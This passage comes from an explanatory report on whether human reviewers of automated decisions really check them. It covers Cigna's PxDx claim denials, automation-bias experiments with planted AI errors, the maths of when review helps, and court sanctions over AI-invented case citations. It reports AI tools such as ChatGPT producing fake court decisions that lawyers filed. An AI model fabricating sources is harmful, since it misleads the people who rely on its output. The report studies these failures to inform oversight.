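Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company declined to explain further and did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after patients had received care. Cigna's criticism was stronger in a health insurance trade press report, Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* (2023), which quotes it in the headline. The company told Healthcare Dive that PxDx was a standard review similar to those of other insurers.

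Some of Cigna's defence is fair. Maya Miller, a ProPublica reporter, accepted in an interview carried by OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, that PxDx automatically approves some claims. Cigna also said that a refusal should not cost patients anything extra if they use a provider in its network, though Van Terheyden did receive a bill. Avoiding extra charges would reduce the harm to those patients, but it does not answer the complaint that nobody considered their claims.

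Cigna has also said that PxDx is not AI and simply matches codes, which seems a reasonable description of the technology. But Unilever's broad definition of AI would cover it, and the distinction matters little to a patient who wants to know whether a doctor read her file. Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was medically unnecessary, which is a clinical judgement, and sent it out under a doctor's name. This weakens what would be a better argument for Cigna, that PxDx resembles the fixed rules that the ICO does not count as decisions. A missing work permit, unlike medical necessity, is a fact that software can check.

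### The lawsuits and state laws

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), a central question was whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that state law requires. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the suit but let others continue. The patients could still try to prove, among other things, that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that software had made it instead.

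A separate case against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, may show more about how reviewers use algorithms. Patients' families say the company relied on a tool called nH Predict to cut off care. Wendell Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who is now a prominent critic of health insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the suit has survived a major challenge and that UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal information.

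When Cigna's doctors were signing refusals, many states already required a doctor to review any refusal of care on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors would have difficulty meeting the state's requirements if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. Some states have since made their rules more specific. A California law in force since January 2025 prohibits insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or any other software tool deny care on grounds of medical necessity, so an insurer could not avoid the law by arguing that its system is not AI. A licensed clinician has to make the decision after considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

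Arizona has gone further on the doctor's own conduct. From mid-2026, a medical director there must personally review a refusal based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. It would be hard to sign 50 refusals in ten seconds and comply with these rules. But many large US employers fund their own health plans, which state insurance laws generally do not cover. To enforce the rules, a regulator would also need records of what a doctor opened and for how long, because a signature does not show how long the review took.

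### What it costs a reviewer to disagree

Cigna kept records of its doctors' work, but it used them to measure speed. Each month, medical directors received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. They were therefore accountable to someone, but the scorecard would not have prompted anyone to ask about a wrong refusal.

Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years, said her managers pressured her when she took longer to review files. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that she found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected the file and avoided an almost certain refusal. Her managers put her on a performance improvement plan and in 2020 warned her that she could lose her job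 if she did not work faster.

Day's account comes from one former employee and is about cases that nurses had prepared, not PxDx. It is still useful because it shows a reviewer who had the knowledge to find mistakes and the power to correct them, but not enough time. In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, so every error Day investigated made her look less efficient than a colleague who missed it.

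Spending the same four minutes on each of 300,000 PxDx claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for two months, instead of 100 hours. Even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. A company that promises human review can calculate this before it buys the software, so if it budgets only 100 hours, it is choosing to have nobody read the files.

Giving reviewers more time would not be enough if they spent it all on the candidates they already favour. An employer could show managers the applications in random order and reveal the scores only after the managers have formed a view. This would be too slow for 10,000 applications, but a manager could do it for a few hundred. The employer could also compare the managers' views with the tool's ratings, including for people like Owen.

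The effort of an override also matters. Tom, the loan officer, can agree with the score in one click, but needs a written reason and his team leader's signature to disagree. An employer could ask for a short reason in both cases and give reviewers credit for the errors they catch. Otherwise even a careful reviewer has good practical reasons, as well as psychological ones, to go along with the machine. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that people may follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility.

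### Admitting that the software decides

The ICO says employers can either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards in article 22C. The February 2026 changes made the second option much easier. UK law previously prohibited solely automated decisions of this kind unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Employers can now make them on almost any of the usual legal grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

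The safeguards require an employer to tell candidates about automated decisions, let them put their case, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the outcome. Few of the employers in the study were doing all of this, mainly because they thought their managers were making the decisions. The managers were not really reviewing them, so candidates lost protection they would have had if their employers had recognised the decisions as automated.

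There is a good case for admitting that the software decides. Suppose the company with 7,000 red candidates tells them that the software decided, and 5 per cent ask for a review, the rate at which Cigna expected patients to appeal against PxDx refusals. Giving each of those 350 people half an hour would take 175 hours, less than a third of the time needed to spend five minutes on every red candidate.

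The other 6,650 would get no human review, and some of them would be good candidates. Employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely query decisions. The ICO could not establish why, but it is hard to challenge a score you have never seen. One employer told candidates in its privacy policy only that screening "may be automated". Another told rejected candidates by email that they could ask for human intervention, but had no process for handling the requests.

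An appeal also needs a reviewer who is willing to disagree. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Van Terheyden is a physician, and many patients who are not would have given up rather than dispute a $350 bill.

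Notice and appeal would work better if the employer also checked some of the people who do not complain. It could pick 200 red candidates at random and have someone who has not seen their scores spend half an hour on each. This would add 100 hours, for a total of 275, and could reveal a fault that affects thousands of applicants. For high-volume recruitment, appeals and random checks together seem a better use of a manager's time than clicking through 7,000 rejections. An employer that adopts this system should stop telling candidates that a person makes every decision.

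## Experiments: does being accountable make people check?

Reviewers who have half an hour for each case may still agree with the software after two minutes. A company might expect them to check more carefully if they know they will have to justify their decisions. Psychologists began testing this idea in the 1990s with pilots and students in flight simulators. In many of the more recent experiments, researchers give doctors AI advice containing deliberate mistakes.

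### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a *commission error* when they follow a machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. They make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong or miss something, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

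The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the map or gauges contradicted, and the students who had it followed 3.92 of them on average. Almost a quarter followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented the errors it caused, but the students would have made more errors overall.

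Omission errors seem to be mainly lapses of vigilance. The task was not too hard, since the group without the aid had little trouble reading the gauges. Students with the aid watched the gauges less closely because the aid was also monitoring them. Those who said afterwards that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation does not show that the attitude caused the errors.

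Another reason people fail to check is that they come to trust a machine that is usually right. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research in which people came to rely more on tools that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. This can happen even when people know the machine makes mistakes. The students in Skitka's experiment guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, below the true figure of 94 per cent, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

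People also discount evidence that contradicts the machine. They may see that the gauge is normal and assume that the computer has detected something they cannot see. A reminder to pay attention might help someone who wasn't checking carefully, but it would probably do less for someone who saw the evidence and gave it too little weight.

### Pilots and students

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied 25 professional pilots used to highly automated aircraft. The pilots flew simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed without warning, for example by not changing altitude when it should have. They missed about 55 per cent of these failures. When a false engine fire warning appeared, pilots shut down the engine although its other indicators were normal, and some later remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

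The researchers told some of the pilots that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, but this made no significant difference. When the researchers went back over the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier report by some of the same researchers, describes the same pattern among students as well as commercial pilots.

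Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, got a more encouraging result. They gave students a similar flight task. Some students had to justify their overall performance, some their accuracy, and others a narrower part of the task, such as how fast they responded, while a comparison group had nothing to justify. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for something narrower did not bring the same improvement. This suggests that Cigna's monthly scorecards, which tracked its doctors' speed, would have done little to make the doctors more accurate.

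One plausible reason imposed accountability helped the students but not the pilots is that pilots already answer to their airline and to regulators, so an interview with a researcher added little. Students in a psychology experiment normally answer to nobody for how well they do. With only 25 pilots split between groups, the researchers could also easily have missed a modest effect, so their result is weak evidence that accountability does nothing for professionals.

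The finding about pilots who *felt* accountable is also weaker than it looks, because nobody randomly assigned them to feel that way. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable. The student experiment is better evidence about cause and effect, but its participants had no careers to protect and no queue of cases waiting.

Later experiments are small but have mostly had similar results to the student study. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students picked out targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared when the researchers made students accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent, and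 the half who expected to justify their strategy took more time over it. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that there is "surprisingly little research" on how accountability works when people deal with machines.

The evidence gives some support to holding reviewers accountable for accuracy, especially if they would otherwise feel that the software is in charge. A hiring manager who rejects thousands of applicants and never hears about them again is probably more like the students than the pilots. But extra care takes time, and if her employer does not allow for it, she will have to choose between accuracy and keeping up with her backlog, even though she is answerable for both.

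### Doctors and planted errors

In the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, published in 2023, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 per cent to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 per cent to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Expertise helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

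A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, gives doctors a fluent argument as well as a score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

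Three physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. For participants' first-choice diagnosis, the adjusted difference was about 18 points.

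These averages probably understate the harm a wrong recommendation does, because they cover all six cases and both groups got the same advice in three of them. If the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from the other three, physicians lost about 23 points on each case with an error. Some physicians also never saw the errors, since only about 70 per cent consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* points out.

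The trial compared good advice with bad advice and had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided. Whether the AI helps on balance therefore depends largely on how often it is wrong.

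The trial is still relevant even though ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and were testing the physicians. Newer models make fewer mistakes of their own, but if anything, a model that is rarely wrong gives a doctor more reason to stop checking.

### What makes reviewers more careful

Many companies tell staff they must check the AI's output. Skitka tested this kind of instruction in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. She told some that they *could* verify the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

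Neither the order to verify nor the prompt made a significant difference. Adding a second person did not help either, although both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. Only the explanation of the two errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Students who received it followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those who had merely been free to check. This is a worthwhile gain for a few minutes of teaching, but these students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

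The result is discouraging for a company that relies on a written rule or a second signature. It is also relevant to the Pakistani trial, in which 20 hours of training did not protect physicians. The training may have reduced the damage, but the trial cannot measure by how much because every participant had taken it.

Explaining the AI's reasoning, which seems a more promising approach, sometimes makes people's decisions less accurate. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The paper concludes that simple explanations may encourage people to rely on the system even when it is wrong.

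Explanations probably help most when they make checking easier. The words "high existing debt" would give Tom, the loan officer in the hypothetical bank, only a reason to agree, whereas a list of the debts with the borrower's date of birth would let him check. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which fits this distinction.

A stricter approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Designs that do this, called *cognitive forcing functions*, include asking for the user's own decision first, making the user wait, and showing the AI's advice only on request. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with simple explanations. The participants also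 gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A company that chooses software by asking its staff what they like may therefore pick a design that makes them more likely to accept wrong advice.

The most recent trial of a remedy instead warned physicians about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them containing serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Each rating was an average of ratings from three other language models.

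Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or quite small. Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped. The warnings also came from machines, and if the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a physician may see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and have even less reason to question it.

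### Being able and willing to disagree

Training and screen design have limited effect if a reviewer's employer does not want her to disagree. EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The system must give its overseer a way to intervene. The overseer also needs enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, the *agency* to override them in practice, and *fitting intentions*, such as wanting the decisions to be fair.

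Three of these roughly match the conditions of knowledge and power that the hypothetical loan refusal illustrated. Fitting intentions are new, and hard to inspect. But Sterz and colleagues do not require a named person or anyone for that person to answer to, though both could affect a reviewer's intentions.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could in principle override the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Accountability discouraged overrides here, since those managers expected to answer for departing from the algorithm but apparently not for following it.

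An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, suggests that reviewers' loyalties matter too. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and some with recommendations from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who answers only to her employer may therefore examine every case carefully and still reproduce the unfairness she is supposed to catch.

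### When the AI is better than the reviewer

A company that solved all these problems would have attentive, independent reviewers, but they could still make its decisions worse if the AI is more accurate than they are. In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that engineers give an operator "an impossible task" when they install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

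Recent results in medicine have made her point harder to dismiss. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* in October, of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them, and choose which question to ask or test to order next. Both the system and human physicians worked through simulated cases, receiving information only when they requested it.

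According to *Better than a Doctor*, a Korean news report (Park, 2026), MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 22 per cent without reference materials and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

The study's results warrant some caution. The physicians were generalists, and Park cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study also used simulations and did not measure what happened to patients, although Microsoft has begun research on real patients with a Boston hospital. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model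 did better than doctors* (2026) reports a similar result from an April study, also in *Science*, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on records of actual emergency patients.

Doctors who review an AI's diagnoses could in principle do better than either the doctors or the AI alone, by accepting its good answers and rejecting its bad ones, but the Microsoft study did not test this. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found no sign of such a benefit in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians, half of them with access to a language model, worked on up to six cases in an hour. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

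This is the reverse of automation bias, and trying to reduce one can make the other worse. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer who looks at every case catches 40 per cent of the errors (80 cases) but wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the correct outputs (98 cases).

She corrects 80 errors and leaves 120. She also overrides 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct outputs, which creates 98 new errors. The total is now 120 + 98 = 218 errors, 18 more than the 200 there were before her review.

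To break even, she would have to correct as many errors as she creates. Her catch rate *c* would have to satisfy 200 × *c* = 98, which means catching 49 per cent of the AI's errors. More generally, if the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs, review reduces the number of errors only when *c* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*) / *e*. The required catch rate rises steeply as the AI improves.

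| AI errors in 10,000 cases | Errors added by overriding 1% of correct outputs | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| 200 | 98 | 49% |
| 50 | About 100 | Impossible |

If an AI makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases and a reviewer wrongly overrides 1 per cent of its correct decisions, she will leave about twice as many errors as the AI made, even if she catches all 50. At that override rate, review adds more errors than it removes whenever the AI makes fewer than about 99 errors in 10,000 cases.

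The physicians who received flawed advice in the two planted-error trials saw wrong recommendations half the time, as in the table's top row. At that error rate, almost any increase in suspicion will look beneficial. It is much less clear that the same warning or training would help reviewers of a system that errs in 2 per cent of cases. Suppose that accountability makes the reviewer in the example more suspicious, so that she catches 60 per cent of the AI's errors but wrongly overrides 1.5 per cent of its correct outputs. She now misses 80 errors and creates 147, for a total of 227. Her employer would see a big improvement if it measured only the errors she caught.

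The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Review is well worth having if the errors she catches are refusals of urgent treatment and the ones she creates are small claims that an insurer pays unnecessarily. In the original example, the 80 errors she corrects need to be only about a quarter more harmful on average than the 98 she creates for review to reduce total harm.

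It also assumes that she reviews every case. Suppose the AI, or a second system, can flag 1,000 doubtful cases that contain 120 of the 200 errors. If she reviews only those, with the same catch and override rates, she corrects 48 errors and creates about nine. The total falls to 161 errors, with a tenth of the work. She could probably do better with more time for each case. But nobody reviews the cases containing the other 80 errors, because they weren't flagged.

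### Accountability when review does not help

If review adds errors, a company can reasonably argue for dropping it. The case for dropping accountability is much weaker, because someone can answer for a decision without having approved it in advance. That person may have to explain why they chose the system, how they set its threshold or why they decided to leave it running.

Priya, who owns the credit model at the hypothetical bank, could do more about 200 errors than a reviewer who sees them one at a time. If she had to explain them to a committee, she might discover that 60 came from the system confusing people with the same name. Fixing that fault would remove all 60. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors would have corrected 24 of them, and would have to start again with the next 10,000 applicants.

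Somebody also has to find out that there are 200 errors. A bank could check a random sample of 500 decisions, which would contain about ten errors. But if its auditors see the AI's answer and behave like the reviewer in the example, they will catch four of the ten and wrongly object to about five correct decisions. They will report nine errors, which is close to the true number by luck, and more than half of those will be correct decisions. It would be better to have two people judge each sampled case independently, without seeing the AI's output, and to look more closely at any case where they disagree with the AI or with each other.

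People affected by a decision want to ask some questions that are not about accuracy, such as how many creditworthy applicants a bank should refuse to avoid one default. A more accurate model can ease this trade-off, but someone at the bank still chooses the cut-off, and Helen, the executive in charge of lending, should be able to defend that choice. Daniel, the refused applicant, may also want reasons and a way to correct his record, and it is of little use to him to know that the system is right 98 per cent of the time.

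Keeping a reviewer for appearances is hard to justify. The EDPS warns that adding a person should not "serve as a means to deflect accountability for the system's decisions". A company may be tempted to use a reviewer that way, because outsiders often blame the person nearest the error. If Tom has four minutes per file and catches 40 per cent of the errors, his signature will be on the 60 per cent he misses. Whoever decided that four minutes was enough should have to explain those errors.

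## Lawyers and invented citations: personal sanctions in practice

A lawyer who signs a court filing has much more control over her work than Tom has over his loan files. She decides what goes into the document, vouches for it, and can be punished if it is false, so courts rarely have trouble finding someone to hold accountable. Even so, lawyers have filed hundreds of documents since 2023 that rely on *hallucinations*, convincing but false AI outputs such as court decisions that don't exist.

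### What a signature promises

In US federal civil cases, at least one lawyer must sign each filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A judge can penalise her for breaking the rule, but only as severely as needed to deter her and others in her position. Citing a case without looking it up is hardly a reasonable inquiry, so the rule covers invented citations even though it does not mention AI.

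England has no single equivalent, but the High Court set out the relevant duties in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Barristers, who argue cases, must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court. Solicitors, who run cases and instruct barristers, must not mislead a court and remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. Any lawyer who uses AI for legal research, or relies on someone else's AI research, must check the results against an authoritative source.

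English judges can criticise a lawyer publicly, make her pay costs she caused the other side, or refer her to her regulator. They can also imprison her for up to two years for contempt of court, but only if she knew the material she gave the court was false or did not honestly believe it was true, not if she was merely careless.

In principle, this arrangement meets all four conditions. The lawyer who signs the filing is named, can usually check within minutes whether a cited case exists, and can delete the citation if it doesn't. She answers to a judge and a regulator, and her opponent gains from finding her mistakes. Nobody had a comparable interest in finding out whether the recruitment software was wrong about Owen.

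### One brief, two firms

*Lacey v. State Farm* shows how the arrangement can still fail. Jacquelyn Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm and wanted internal documents that the company said were legally privileged. On 7 April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute, asked both sides for another brief. Lacey's lawyers came from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, and their sworn accounts are attached to Wilner's order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025).

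Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was the most senior lawyer on the team. He was preparing for a trial due to start on 14 April, the day the brief was due. On 9 April he emailed K&L Gates an outline containing case citations. He did not tell his colleagues that he had done some of the research with Google's Gemini and two AI tools sold to lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision.

An associate at K&L Gates drafted the brief from the outline and his own research. A partner there made general comments. Copeland then approved the revisions, said his firm would finalise and file the brief, and signed it. Wilner named Copeland in his order but chose not to "name-and-shame" all the lawyers.

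| | Copeland, Ellis George | Associate, K&L Gates | Partner, K&L Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Wrote the outline, approved and signed the brief | Drafted the brief | Commented on the draft |
| Knew about the AI research | Yes | No | No |
| Citations checked before filing | None | Those he had found himself | None |
| Assumption | Someone had checked the final brief | The outline's citations were already checked | Checking would be part of finalising the brief |
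| Personal sanction | None | None | None |

About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Wilner could not verify two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. About two hours later they filed a revised brief that fixed those two but still contained around half a dozen AI errors, apparently including another invented case. The associate's covering email said the two errors had been "inadvertently included". Wilner learned that the lawyers had used AI only after he ordered them to explain themselves under oath.

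Both firms had taken precautions. K&L Gates blocked lawyers without specific training from using AI tools, and none of its lawyers had used AI on the brief. They received the invented citations in an email from a colleague they trusted. Copeland had learned of CoCounsel at a training session at his firm. He had read the California State Bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to double-check his sources.

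On 5 May Wilner threw out the supplemental briefs and refused to order the disclosure Lacey had sought. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them, most of it to cover his own fees for dealing with the problem. K&L Gates had argued that it should pay nothing because it had neither signed nor filed the brief, and Ellis George had argued that Copeland was not the main drafter. Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle" and found that the lawyers' conduct, taken together, was "tantamount to bad faith", but he accepted their apologies and sanctioned none of them individually.

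Making the firms pay is defensible, since they can set rules for checking work and an individual associate usually cannot. But it is surprising in a system that relies on personal signatures. Copeland's name was on the brief from the start, yet Wilner still needed sworn statements from three lawyers to work out what had happened. Lacey, who had done nothing wrong, lost her chance to get the documents through that motion. At five minutes per citation, one person could have checked every citation in the brief in two and a quarter hours.

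A federal judge in Delaware divided responsibility differently. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers broke professional conduct rules, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the team's local lawyer, took responsibility for the filing's errors but said he had received it at the last minute. If the judge spared him because he lacked time, the ruling applied something like the second condition.

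### From one case to more than 2,000

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first of these cases to become widely known. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. The publicity made it hard for any US lawyer to claim that the risk was unknown.

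Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated content, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Charlotin had identified 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

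Lawyers were involved in a minority of the US cases. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 US entries in the database for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. About a fifth of the 587 recorded a professional sanction. Where there was a payment, the median was $3,000.

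The database count can rise even as the error rate falls, because lawyers use AI much more than they did in 2023, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases. The count is therefore not proof that sanctions have failed. Suppose that lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2 per cent of them contain an invented case, and courts catch half of those. The database gains ten entries. A few years later, lawyers file 10,000 such briefs in a year, only 0.5 per cent contain an invented case, and courts catch 80 per cent of those. The database gains 40 entries that year, although the error rate has fallen by three-quarters.

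eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection explains the rise, because people would then also have found many more old cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a fair point, but not a strong one, since few people have any reason to check the citations in a case that finished two years ago.

The list grew by about three cases a day between June and December 2025, then by about five a day until May 2026, and by about five a day again from May to October. The pace may have stopped rising because lawyers and litigants have become more careful, or only because Charlotin and his contributors cannot process cases any faster.

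Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so researchers cannot turn the count into an error rate. They also have no comparable group of lawyers who face no sanctions. People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, but they also lack legal training and often access to good databases, so their larger share of the US cases is weak evidence about deterrence. Sanctions may well have prevented many errors, but researchers could not tell from the count. They could learn more by drawing a random sample of filings from each year and checking every citation.

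### Punishment for the second mistake

Several US courts have made the penalty depend on how lawyers behave once someone notices the error. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit, also a federal appeals court, ordered lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said the penalty might have been lower if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

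The largest sum in Vaquill's analysis of cases involving US lawyers is $110,204.38, from orders in December 2025 and March 2026 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. The lawyers had deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up.

This approach gives lawyers a good reason to admit mistakes. It does less to make them check their citations, and some do not check properly even after a warning. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes a brief that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had to correct because it cited fake cases. The corrected version contained more of them. Copeland and his colleagues made much the same mistake. Fear of punishment should work best just after a judge has caught the first error, so these cases suggest that it is not enough to make lawyers check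 everything. They are not typical, though, because lawyers who fix everything after a warning are less likely to make the news.

### Ayinde and the people in charge

The High Court's judgment of 6 June 2025 covered two English cases. In the first, a trainee barrister challenged Haringey council's refusal to house a homeless man while it reviewed his case. She cited five decisions that did not exist. The council's solicitor wrote to Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed her, saying he could not find them.

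The law centre's paralegal repeatedly asked the barrister for copies. The barrister eventually drafted a reply that dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". The solicitor supervising the paralegal asked only for "me" and "I" to be changed to "we", then approved it. A judge later ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

The barrister denied using AI to prepare the document. The High Court of Justice concluded that either she had deliberately cited fake cases or her denial was untrue, and that either would be contempt. It still decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because others might have failed in training her, supervising her and giving her work, and a case against her alone could not deal with that. She said that nobody had checked her written work in the second half of her training. Her chambers, the group of barristers she trained with,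 disputed that its supervision was inadequate.

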